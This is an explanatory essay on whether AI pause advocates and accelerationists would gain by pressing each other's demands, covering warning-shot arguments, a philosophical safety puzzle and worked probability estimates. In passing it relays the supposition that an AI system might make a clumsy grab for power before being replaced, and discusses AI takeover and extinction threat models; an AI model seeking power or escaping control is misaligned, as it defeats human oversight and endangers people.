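# Should AI Pause Advocates and Accelerationists Adopt Each Other's Tactics? The Arguments and the Evidence

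## The two movements and the terms of the dispute

Pause advocates campaign for governments to halt or slow the development of more capable AI. Accelerationists believe companies and researchers should develop it as fast as they can. The two camps have been arguing since about 2022, at first online among people who build AI or follow it closely, and later at street protests and in American elections. Many pause advocates fear that systems smarter than people will escape human control and kill everyone. Accelerationists expect the same systems to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and they believe that each year of delay means the deaths of people whom the technology could have saved.

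On 1 April 2025, Will Petillo posted an essay titled *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument takes place. He wrote it as a joke, but people debated it seriously. Whether such a switch makes sense depends on who the two sides are and what they would exchange.

### The pause advocates

The organised campaign for a pause grew out of an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the letter and identifies the institute as the group's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and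 has since opened chapters in many countries. It keeps to marches, lobbying and public education. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

The word "pause" undersells what the group wants. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty that every UN member state would sign, and for an international agency on the model of the IAEA, the body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve large training runs in advance, and the release of models as well. Nobody could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee that it was safe. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

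- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The demand does not cover narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images. Inspectors would look for forbidden training runs by tracking chips, watching energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. AI companies passed the GPT-4 line long ago, so today the 2024 wording would forbid training another model as capable as those already on sale, unless its makers could guarantee its safety. The proposal also concedes that there may be no way to keep such systems under control, in which case the pause would never end.

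PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology. Its demand is close to PauseAI's. It wants frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems, to stop "until it is safe to proceed", and in *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, she names an international treaty as the goal. Like PauseAI, the group lobbies, petitions and demonstrates within the law. In 2026 the two organisations fell out over how to treat opponents, though both still wanted a treaty. The LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* relayed an email in which PauseAI withdrew its support from the American group's leaders. PauseAI objected to public attacks on the character of people who work on AI and called such attacks incompatible with nonviolence, which several commenters thought absurd. One commenter quoted a statement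 in which Elmore says it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them.

Stop AI split off earlier. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, launched the group in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out". Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. Neither founder remains in the group, and its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence. Stop AI also makes a different demand. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI smarter than humans. (Other writers use the term for AI that merely matches people at most mental tasks, and call anything beyond that "superintelligence".) A PauseAI member could in principle welcome a superintelligent system one day, if someone proved it safe and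 a democracy controlled it, but Stop AI's ban would prohibit even that system.

A much broader coalition, organised by the American nonprofit Irreplaceable, formed in 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI". According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August. On 20 October it staged a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses to demand a pause in development while the public and Congress set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch, but not PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI.

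Human extinction is one of this coalition's many concerns, along with layoffs, electricity bills, data centres and AI's effects on children. Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown concerns systems that could threaten humanity's existence. The timetable in its *Our Plan* runs through the 2028 elections to binding federal regulation by 1 January 2030 and does not include a treaty.

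That last point is a little at odds with the slogan, which comes from the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, presents that campaign as the model for an AI movement. He recounts how the defence analyst Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and expected a simple, two-sided demand to win wide support. A two-sided freeze answers the objection that the rival will carry on, as does PauseAI's treaty, at least on paper, but a federal law answers it only if other countries follow.

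Calls for a slowdown have also reached people who belong to no activist group. Popular video creators promote Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, says it will deliver the pledge to lawmakers. The pledge asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but does not specify how slow.

### The accelerationists

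Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before starting a computer chip company. The name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which much of the worry about AI and extinction had developed. In 2022 Verdon and other pseudonymous writers set out a theory that drew on thermodynamics. They argued that the universe favours life and intelligence because living and thinking things are good at capturing energy and using it up. In their view, civilisation tends to grow in that direction anyway, so people should help it along and resist any central authority that tries to hold AI back. The theory offers little argument for the step from what physics favours to what people ought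 to do. Most followers probably did not mind, since for many of them e/acc meant a tag after their user name, a stock of memes and a general impatience with people they called "doomers" and "decels".

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it he embraced accelerationism by name and described deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been delayed as a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among his enemies and Beff Jezos among his patron saints.

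The industry's political spending is also a separate matter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC to which Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other tech leaders had given $50 million by February 2026. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future backs congressional candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI.

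"The accelerationists" are several actors with different aims, even though Andreessen's name is linked to both e/acc and a super PAC. E/acc's adherents want speed as a matter of principle. The movement has no membership, treasury or officers, so nobody can commit it to a strategy. A super PAC has donors, lawyers and a list of races, and its donors want particular laws to pass or fail. A company may favor light regulation this year and ask for federal rules the next, if those rules would spare it from following fifty sets of state rules.

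Even within OpenAI, people disagree. Brockman gave money to Leading the Future, while employees signed a public letter in July 2026 that asked the US government for ways to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Irreplaceable now quotes him on its walkout page, beside activists' slogans that he is unlikely to endorse.

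The difference also affects how to interpret the evidence. A super PAC's win in a primary is very weak evidence about whether memes change opinion. The proposal that "accelerationists should campaign for a pause" also means something different for an anonymous account, which can change its position overnight, than for a committee that has promised its donors lighter rules.

### Groups between the poles

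Many organisations want safeguards on AI without asking for a pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has campaigned with Demand Progress and Public Citizen against pre-emption, in which a federal law or order would override state AI laws. The group's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports more than 25,000 signed petitions. The petition is meant to preserve state rules and does not address the pace of development.

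In Britain, Pull The Plug says on its *About Us* page that it is not against AI. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about the technology. Such an assembly might or might not vote for a pause.

In July, AI company staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, want the United States to have tools for slowing AI if the need arises. They left open when those tools should be used. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives.

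The boundaries between the movements and other groups are not always clear. Public Citizen, which signed up to defend state laws, is also a partner in the Freeze AI walkout, and Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI's British branch in London in February 2026. Some of the terms are also ambiguous. Pause advocates want a "moratorium", or temporary legal ban, on training powerful models, while some opponents of regulation have wanted one on state AI laws. Similarly, "freeze" in a headline can refer to either the technology or the rules.

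### Demands and methods

That London march illustrates a distinction central to much of the dispute, between a group's demand (what it asks for) and its method (how it presses for it). The method was a walk by more than 300 people from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. The demand, in the press release from PauseAI (2026), was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Either could have changed without the other, since the same people could have asked for the same statement by letter or marched the same route for more data centres.

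The advice to "adopt the other side's tactics" can mean two things. The first is that a group may copy its opponents' methods but keep its own demand. Pause advocates would do this if they set up a super PAC to elect candidates who favour a treaty, and accelerationists would do it if they held mass rallies for faster AI. Political groups commonly borrow methods in this way, and not only from opponents. Leading the Future, for example, took its approach from the cryptocurrency industry's spending in the 2024 elections.

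The other meaning is that a group presses its opponents' demand in the hope of reaching its own goal. A pause advocate would lobby for lighter regulation, expecting the results to frighten people into a pause, and an accelerationist would lobby for strict safety rules to prevent a disaster that would turn the public against AI. Petillo's title proposes this, and the switching argument is the claim that it would work. Evidence that copied methods succeed doesn't support that argument, because a group that copies a method still tells the public what it wants.

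The switching argument relies on the idea of a warning shot, a visible AI accident that does serious but survivable harm and could change opinion or policy. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes a passage in which Elmore imagines a "successful" warning shot, one that rallies the world to a pause. The word "successful" implies that an accident might happen and rally nobody.

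A campaign backfires when its effect is the opposite of what its organisers intended. Pause advocates themselves worry about this, and PauseAI warns that governments could implement a pause so badly that it backfires. Someone who follows the switching argument tries to cause a backfire on purpose, by campaigning for a policy in the hope that this will discredit it.

E/acc began as a countermovement, a movement organised to oppose another movement's demands. It formed in reaction to effective altruists who urged caution about AI, and it was already a year old when PauseAI held its first protest. Each camp has since treated stopping the other as its purpose, which is part of why a proposal that they adopt each other's tactics could be mistaken for an April Fools' joke.

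There are three positions in the dispute. The switching argument is that each camp would reach its own goal sooner by campaigning for the other's demand, because disasters turn the public against a technology. The case for open campaigning is that each camp should say what it wants and build support for it, whatever methods it borrows. The fatalist position is that no campaign, honest or devious, can change how fast AI develops.

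## The argument that each side should press for what the other wants

Will Petillo is active in PauseAI, and he does not believe the conclusion of his own *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*. He ended the essay by telling anyone who liked the idea to check the date, and by warning that clever schemes in complex systems can have irreversible consequences. He later conceded that this warning was a weak argument. He wrote a longer rebuttal, *Explaining the Joke*, because he thought the original had enough "grains of truth" to need one. The reasoning comes down to five premises:

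1. Government policy determines how fast AI develops.
2. Public opinion determines which policies governments can adopt.
3. Visible disasters turn the public against a technology more powerfully than anything else does.
4. Fast development without guardrails makes such a disaster almost certain, and the clampdown that follows could last for decades.
5. The worst dangers of superintelligent AI will give no clear evidence until it is too late, while safety work on today's systems prevents minor catastrophes and lets development carry on.

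If the first four are true, accelerationists should campaign for safety rules now. If the fifth is also true, pause advocates should let developers rush. Petillo implies this second piece of advice but doesn't state it outright. He only compares near-term safety work to equipping a car for rough terrain so that it can drive more smoothly off a cliff.

His main example is nuclear power, which is statistically safer than fossil fuels but has stagnated for decades. He blames this on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima rather than on environmental activists, but offers no evidence beyond the sequence of events. A commenter pointed out that all three accidents happened in the peaceful use of nuclear power, so the comparison leaves out the arms race. If governments come to see AI mainly as a weapon, a frightened public may have less say over it than it had over power stations.

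Some readers took the joke at least partly seriously. One disagreed that people who fear AI should push for faster development, but agreed that accelerationists who want very powerful AI in the long run should accept some delay now. Another wrote approvingly that "we needed people going fast to get seatbelts". A third thought simple honesty was usually the better policy, but would not rule out a clever scheme if someone had done the considerable work of checking it.

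The claim that haste will cause a conspicuous, survivable accident is in tension with the claim that the real danger comes without warning. Both can be true only if weak systems fail in public before strong ones fail fatally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, make a similar argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to shut it down, so any warning shot would almost have to come from a much dumber AI, and they advise against waiting for one.

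### Guardrails as insurance for accelerationists

The best-known recent warning that a disaster could ruin the AI industry comes from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he called a "Hindenburg moment" for AI "very plausible". The *Hindenburg* was a German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and the public lost its trust in airships. Wooldridge spoke on the day he gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised". According to RNZ (2026), he has in mind disasters such as a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles or an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He expects a disaster of this kind and thinks it could permanently damage public trust.

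This is Petillo's fourth premise, stated seriously by someone outside e/acc. Wooldridge blames commercial pressure, which he calls "unbearable". If he is right about the pressure, voluntary caution won't help much, because a company that stops to test its product loses customers to one that doesn't. An accelerationist who wanted to avoid the disaster would need a rule that binds every company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to giving this advice. In October 2024, its *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" without preventing the risks. The company asked for narrow rules under which developers would publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, and someone would check that the statements were true. It also suggested that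 safety requirements might speed AI up, since its safety research had often helped its other work. Anthropic wanted the rules for the sake of safety too, so it was not switching sides, but an accelerationist who cares only about speed could make the same argument.

Petillo's essay says accelerationists should want safety measures "immediately". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since given a reason for waiting. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The company therefore asked for little more than transparency. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. As evidence for the change, he cites Claude Mythos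 Preview, a model that showed how much damage frontier systems could do to cybersecurity. He moved from supporting light rules to supporting heavy ones without needing a disaster to persuade him, though he is not a typical member of the public.

After the takedown of an Anthropic model in 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both favour light regulation, attacked the federal government's "arbitrary, unexplained" use of its export-control powers. In remarks quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they predicted that companies would hold back new models because they could not tell when the government might act next. This is roughly the improvised clampdown accelerationists are supposed to fear, but Chilson and Thierer treated it as a case against intervention, not as a reason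 for the industry to ask for clear rules first.

I think their reaction points to the central disagreement, which is whether moderate rules make harsh ones more or less likely. None of Petillo's premises addresses this. Moderate rules might prevent the accident that would provoke harsh ones, but they might also make harsh ones easier to impose by creating an agency with inspectors, a budget and a habit of asking for more power. An accelerationist can believe everything Wooldridge says about accidents and still oppose guardrails for the second reason.

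### Accidents as an alarm for pause advocates

Almost no one openly defends campaigning for speed in order to cause an alarming accident, but hoping for such an accident is much more common. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that she has lost count of the people, ostensibly on her own side, who have told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". She finds the hope callous and refuses to share it. Some of her readers defended a milder version. One suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity", moments when the public and policymakers are paying attention for whatever reason, and keeping policy proposals ready for them.

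The hope seems to exist inside the companies as well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, told NDTV that the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom he did not name, had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Russell himself does not want governments to wait for a disaster. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being.

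Others have defended the premise without endorsing the strategy. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous lc (2022) argued against people who thought a disaster would change nothing because governments had learned so little from COVID. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for planning because the response to such an event could be good or bad. Its author thinks partial failures are more likely than early AI safety writers assumed. Developers replace their models often, so a system might make a clumsy grab for power before its successor arrives, and one that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others might overestimate its chances. The essay also says that encouraging warning shots would have its own dangers.

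The most careful argument that safety work can do harm comes from philosophy. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) ask readers of *AI Safety* to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. It would be wrong to hand it over, since a fall now breaks a few bones and a fall later kills her. The version for AI has four premises:

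- AI will certainly have a safety failure at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result we should expect.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

The conclusion is that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is implausible but the steps leading to it seem sound, and they think it is hard to avoid. They allow that safety might improve faster than danger grows. But they argue that safety depends on fallible people and regulators, and that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision.

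Cappelen and colleagues argue that an early failure is better simply because a weaker system causes it, not because of any effect on public opinion. In a footnote, they consider the objection that a large failure might end AI development for good, while an early one would be too mild to do so. They find this somewhat naive but admit that they have no knock-down reply. Petillo's version faces a similar problem, since an accident small enough for a pause advocate to tolerate may be too small to change policy. By Cappelen and colleagues' definition, even a small failure is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

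A reader who posted *AI Safety* on LessWrong made the simpler objection that the main safety measure requested by the people the paper criticizes is a halt to development. Chalk leads the climber higher, whereas a halt keeps her where she is. So even if the argument works, it counts against patches that let development continue and gives pause advocates no reason to stop asking for a pause.

Economists have a related argument about learning. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that a regulator who can discover AI's harms only by watching people use it may want them to adopt it faster. Suppose that AI brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods, that it also does damage *d* with probability *μ*, and that the second period counts for a fraction *δ* of the first. Full adoption reveals whether the damage is real, and the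 regulator can then withdraw the technology. Its expected value is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

If the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the chance of damage is 40% and *δ* is 0.9, rushing has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.54 in the second. The net expected gain is 0.34, so rushing is worthwhile even though the regulator began as a pessimist. If nobody can withdraw the technology once people have adopted it, rushing has an expected loss of 0.38.

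Gans wants to find harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks so that society can keep the rest of the technology. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments while the damage is still easy to limit. However, Acemoglu and Lensman find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time regardless of how many people use the technology. There is therefore a respectable case for going fast to discover harms, but it is strongest when mistakes are reversible, and pause advocates fear AI because they think the worst mistake would be irreversible.

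### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that faster AI development raises the chance of a serious but survivable accident from 15% to 40%, and that 30% of such accidents bring a lasting halt to development. The chance of a halt then rises by 7.5 percentage points, from 4.5% to 12%. If pause advocates wanted only a halt, they should push for faster development.

But pause advocates want a halt to avoid an unrecoverable catastrophe, such as human extinction, and speed directly affects the chance of one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if development never halts and zero if it does, an assumption that favors the switching argument. Suppose also that faster development adds 1 percentage point because developers take more risks with powerful systems, and another 2 because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. Without a switch, the overall chance of catastrophe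 is 95.5% of 20%, or 19.1%. With a switch, it is 88% of 23%, or 20.2%. The extra accidents make a halt more likely, but the overall chance of catastrophe still rises slightly.

The table shows that the answer is sensitive to the inputs. Each row changes only the inputs listed in it, and the percentages are the overall chance of catastrophe.

| Assumption | No switch | Pause advocates switch |
|---|---|---|
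| Original numbers | 19.1% | 20.2% |
| Lost preparation time does no harm | 19.1% | 18.5% |
| 60% of accidents bring a lasting halt | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| 30% of accidents bring a halt, but only 10% after a switch | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Risk without a halt starts at 50%, and speed still adds 3 points | 47.8% | 46.6% |
| Risk without a halt starts at 50%, and speed adds 7.5 points | 47.8% | 50.6% |

With the original numbers, switching is worthwhile only if speed adds less than about 1.7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or if at least about 48% of accidents lead to a halt. Switching also looks better to someone who is already very pessimistic, because a halt would then prevent more risk. This advantage disappears if speed multiplies the risk instead of adding a fixed amount, as in the last row. In that case, switching is worthwhile only if speed raises the risk by less than about 8.5%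 of its original level, whatever that level was.

The value of preparation time is hard to estimate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that nobody can scale back. They find that society gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how much developers may scale it up in each period and revising the cap as information comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later and gives people time to reduce the harm. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives reasons why early preparation might be worth less than it seems. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge about today's systems may not apply to later ones. In one illustration, half of that knowledge remains useful after each unit gain in capability. Still, waiting for better research tools leaves people unprotected in the meantime,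 so a pause advocate can't simply lower the value of preparation time from 2 points to zero.

The share of accidents that bring a halt matters even more, because pause advocates influence it. Elmore imagines an AI that runs hospital machines and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals blame a power cut or a bad firmware update, relatives suspect murder, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on. She argues that an accident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. Somebody has to teach them beforehand, and a movement that has switched to campaigning for speed is not doing so. If the share falls from 30% to 10% as a result, the chance of a halt after a switch is 4%, below the original 4.5%, so the 7.5-point gain is gone even without counting the added danger.

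No activist group could raise the chance of an accident from 15% to 40%. A small campaign would have a small effect on accidents and a similarly small effect on catastrophe, so the net effect would probably have the same sign but be close to zero, while the damage to the group's reputation would be no smaller.

The argument that accelerationists should press for guardrails needs fewer assumptions. If 30% of accidents bring a lasting halt, guardrails that cut the chance of an accident from 40% to 15% also cut the chance of a halt by 7.5 percentage points. If a halt lasts twenty years, the guardrails prevent an expected eighteen months of delay, so they bring AI sooner on average as long as they add less delay than that themselves. If only 5% of accidents brought a halt, that limit would fall to three months.

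### Only one half requires more harm

Pause advocates would risk more than accelerationists by switching tactics, although Petillo's title makes the two halves of the argument look symmetrical. If accidents turn out not to change policy, accelerationists who backed guardrails will have lost some time and probably prevented some injuries. Pause advocates who backed speed will have brought forward the systems they feared and helped cause accidents that persuaded nobody.

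The two sides also differ in how honest they can be about following this advice. Anthropic could publish its reasoning about knee-jerk regulation on its website, because a company loses nothing by saying that it wants sensible rules now to avoid bad ones later. A pause group could hardly announce that it opposes a safety rule because the resulting deaths would persuade people to support a pause. It would have to hide its reasons, and if they came out after an accident, its opponents would have an excellent argument against the pause at the moment the group had been waiting for.

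One reading of Petillo's fifth premise involves no extra harm. Pause advocates could leave work on chatbot errors and offensive output to others and spend their own time on stopping development. That may be a sensible division of labour, but they would still be campaigning openly for a pause, as PauseAI already does.

### If both sides switch

Apart from any problem with accidents, the essay's advice could cancel itself out because it is addressed to both camps. Suppose each camp can put one unit of pressure on policy. Today the accelerationists push for speed and the pause advocates push for caution, so the net pressure is zero. If both switch, it is still zero. If only the pause advocates switch, there are two units for speed, and if only the accelerationists switch, there are two for caution.

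So a camp gains by switching, compared with today, only if the other stays put. If its opponents have already switched, a camp that believes the theory still has a reason to follow them, but doing so only cancels out the effect of their switch. Neither camp could be sure of the other's position, because nobody can make promises on behalf of e/acc, and a movement willing to campaign for the opposite of what it wants gives its opponents little reason to trust its promises.

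If the camps are unequal, switching reverses the outcome. Suppose accelerationists have five units of pressure and pause advocates have two, which may be closer to the truth given the money behind Leading the Future. The net pressure is three units in favour of speed before the switch and three in favour of caution after it. The accelerationists would get the guardrails they were now pressing for, while the pause advocates would be campaigning unsuccessfully against the kind of rules they used to demand.

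## The argument for campaigning openly for one's own goal

In *Explaining the Joke*, a rebuttal of his own joke, Petillo first concedes that people who worry about AI seriously argue that demanding a pause can backfire if the demand comes too early, sounds alarmist or brings in campaigners who garble the message. He thinks this happens only in extreme cases, and that asking for a pause is the way to get one.

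### What asking for a pause achieves

Petillo's main reason is that a warning shot persuades only people who are ready to recognise it, which is also the point of Elmore's hospital example. In April 2025 he saw American politics dividing into two views of AI. Liberals thought the technology was overhyped but already harmful in the hands of greedy corporations, and conservatives saw a race with China that the United States had to win. Neither view treats AI as dangerous in itself, so an accident might only confirm what people already believed. He compares PauseAI's work to carving a riverbed before a flood.

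That is a good argument for preparing, but preparation doesn't always require a public campaign. A think tank can draft a treaty privately and keep it until someone wants it. But campaigners have to build public understanding openly, over years.

Petillo also argues that delaying a halt creates opponents to it. If everyone decided tomorrow that burning fossil fuels was a mistake, the world still couldn't stop immediately, and energy companies would fight even a compromise. AI will become just as hard to remove as businesses and governments come to depend on it. This is a further problem for pause advocates who switch sides, because speeding up adoption would make a halt more disruptive and any given accident less likely to bring one about.

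Campaigning early also gives a group practice. Petillo describes volunteers who would rather debate than organise, and organisers who spend their time soothing bruised egos. A group that holds its first meeting only after a disaster will have to learn to handle these problems in the weeks when it most needs to be effective. Petillo also thinks five to ten personal letters can move a legislator who has no settled view on AI, though the figure comes from his own interviews and is best read as a campaigner's estimate.

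In his most original argument, Petillo imagines an international pause that governments really enforce but that lasts only five minutes. It would achieve nothing directly, but it could happen only if countries had agreed on monitoring, voters had understood the issue and industry lobbyists had lost. He cares more about those conditions than about the pause, and he thinks asking for a pause is the quickest way to find out which of them is missing. Refusals can be hard to interpret, since a senator worried about a donor may talk about China instead. But a pause group that lobbied for faster AI would hear "yes" from the same senator and learn nothing about what stands in the way of a treaty.

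Petillo relies on Elmore's 2023 argument that public campaigning works. Elmore argues that movements need both insiders, who advise officials and negotiate with companies, and outsiders, who march and petition and so make the insiders' requests look moderate. Studies of whether protest has this moderating effect have had mixed results. Elmore also thinks campaigners should tell legislators what a law must achieve and leave the wording to them. "Pause AI" suits this purpose because it is short and hard to misrepresent, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything.

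Her historical examples include the abolition of slavery, votes for women and Prohibition. She counts Prohibition as a success for its campaigners whether or not it was a good idea, though it lasted only thirteen years. Her examples are all campaigns that succeeded, so they don't show how often campaigns succeed.

### Honest plans and clever ones

Finally, Petillo argues that society's response to AI is so chaotic that unintended effects will probably outweigh the intended ones. He says people should therefore make "broadly good decisions" and be ready to act when an opportunity appears. He connects this with virtue ethics, which puts good character ahead of calculating results.

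Unpredictability alone is not a reason to prefer open campaigning to a clever scheme. If the effects of a scheme are impossible to predict, so are those of an honest march. Open campaigning also depends on a long chain of events: campaigners must persuade voters, voters must press politicians, politicians must negotiate, rival states must sign an agreement and inspectors must catch cheats. If each of those five steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole chain has about a 17% chance, the same as a five-step scheme with the same odds at each step.

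An open campaign that stalls at the third step has still taught voters something about AI and may have won a weaker rule, whereas a switching scheme that stalls there leaves AI developing faster, with no accident or with one that changed nothing. Treaty campaigners can also at least count votes to track their progress. People running a switching scheme would struggle to tell how they were doing, because a run of fast, accident-free development looks the same whether the plan is about to work or has already failed.

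Because outcomes are hard to predict, campaigners have more reason to choose plans that would do some good even if they only partly succeeded. Honest plans usually would, though the early history of the AI safety movement may be an exception.

### How warnings about AI helped to build it

From the 2000s onwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told anyone who would listen that superintelligent AI was possible, that it would be immensely powerful, and that it would kill everyone if its makers got it wrong. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes what happened when this message reached rich and ambitious people:

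- Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another of the movement's main donors, also invested early.
- The Future of Life Institute held a conference at which Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety. Months later both were among the founders of OpenAI.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist organisations, directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and its head took a seat on the board.
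- In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic and gave ideas about AI safety as their reason. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by effective altruism's second-largest donor, soon invested $500 million.

The podcast episode *EP 7* describes the 2015 conference as an attempt to get people building AI and people worried about it to talk, since each group thought the other crazy or reckless. According to Landau-Taylor, effective altruists later invited the leaders of AI companies to recruit at effective altruism conferences, and publicly turned against the companies only in 2022.

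Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2023 post, reprinted in Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind find money and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic, so "more than anyone else" may be an exaggeration. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, makes the more modest claim that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

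The claim that the warnings made AI arrive sooner is an inference, because it depends on what Thiel, Musk and Altman would have done without them. The inference looks fairly strong for DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of the company, notes that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone agreed with him, which suggests that other backers would have been hard to find. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream, so later companies may have needed the movement less. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* argues that market forces would have produced AGI "sooner or later" anyway, but pause advocates care about how soon it arrives.

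Landau-Taylor says he saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether their publicity might inspire people to build the AI they feared. By his account, both found this entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He thinks pause advocates are now repeating the mistake with governments. He expects that if they convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

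On LessWrong's page for *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, even some critics accepted the outline of its history, but its forecast met more resistance. One reader pointed out that a government could multiply the $0.1 billion he estimated was spent on AI safety many times over, but could hardly do the same with the $200 billion already going into more capable systems. Others attacked Landau-Taylor's claim that delay is pointless because American institutions are getting worse. They want the time for technical research, which accumulates regardless of who is in office. A reader of the same piece on the Effective Altruism Forum added that slower development gives people longer to learn from failures that do damage without wiping anyone out. Such failures are also valuable under the argument for switching tactics, but switching would leave less time to learn from them.

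Petillo accepts the history too but draws a different lesson from it. He says the early advocates thought countries and companies could never agree to stop, so they looked for a few trustworthy people who might build superintelligence first and use it to keep everyone else safe. He argues that their mistake was trying to bypass cooperation, which a public campaign for a treaty tries to create.

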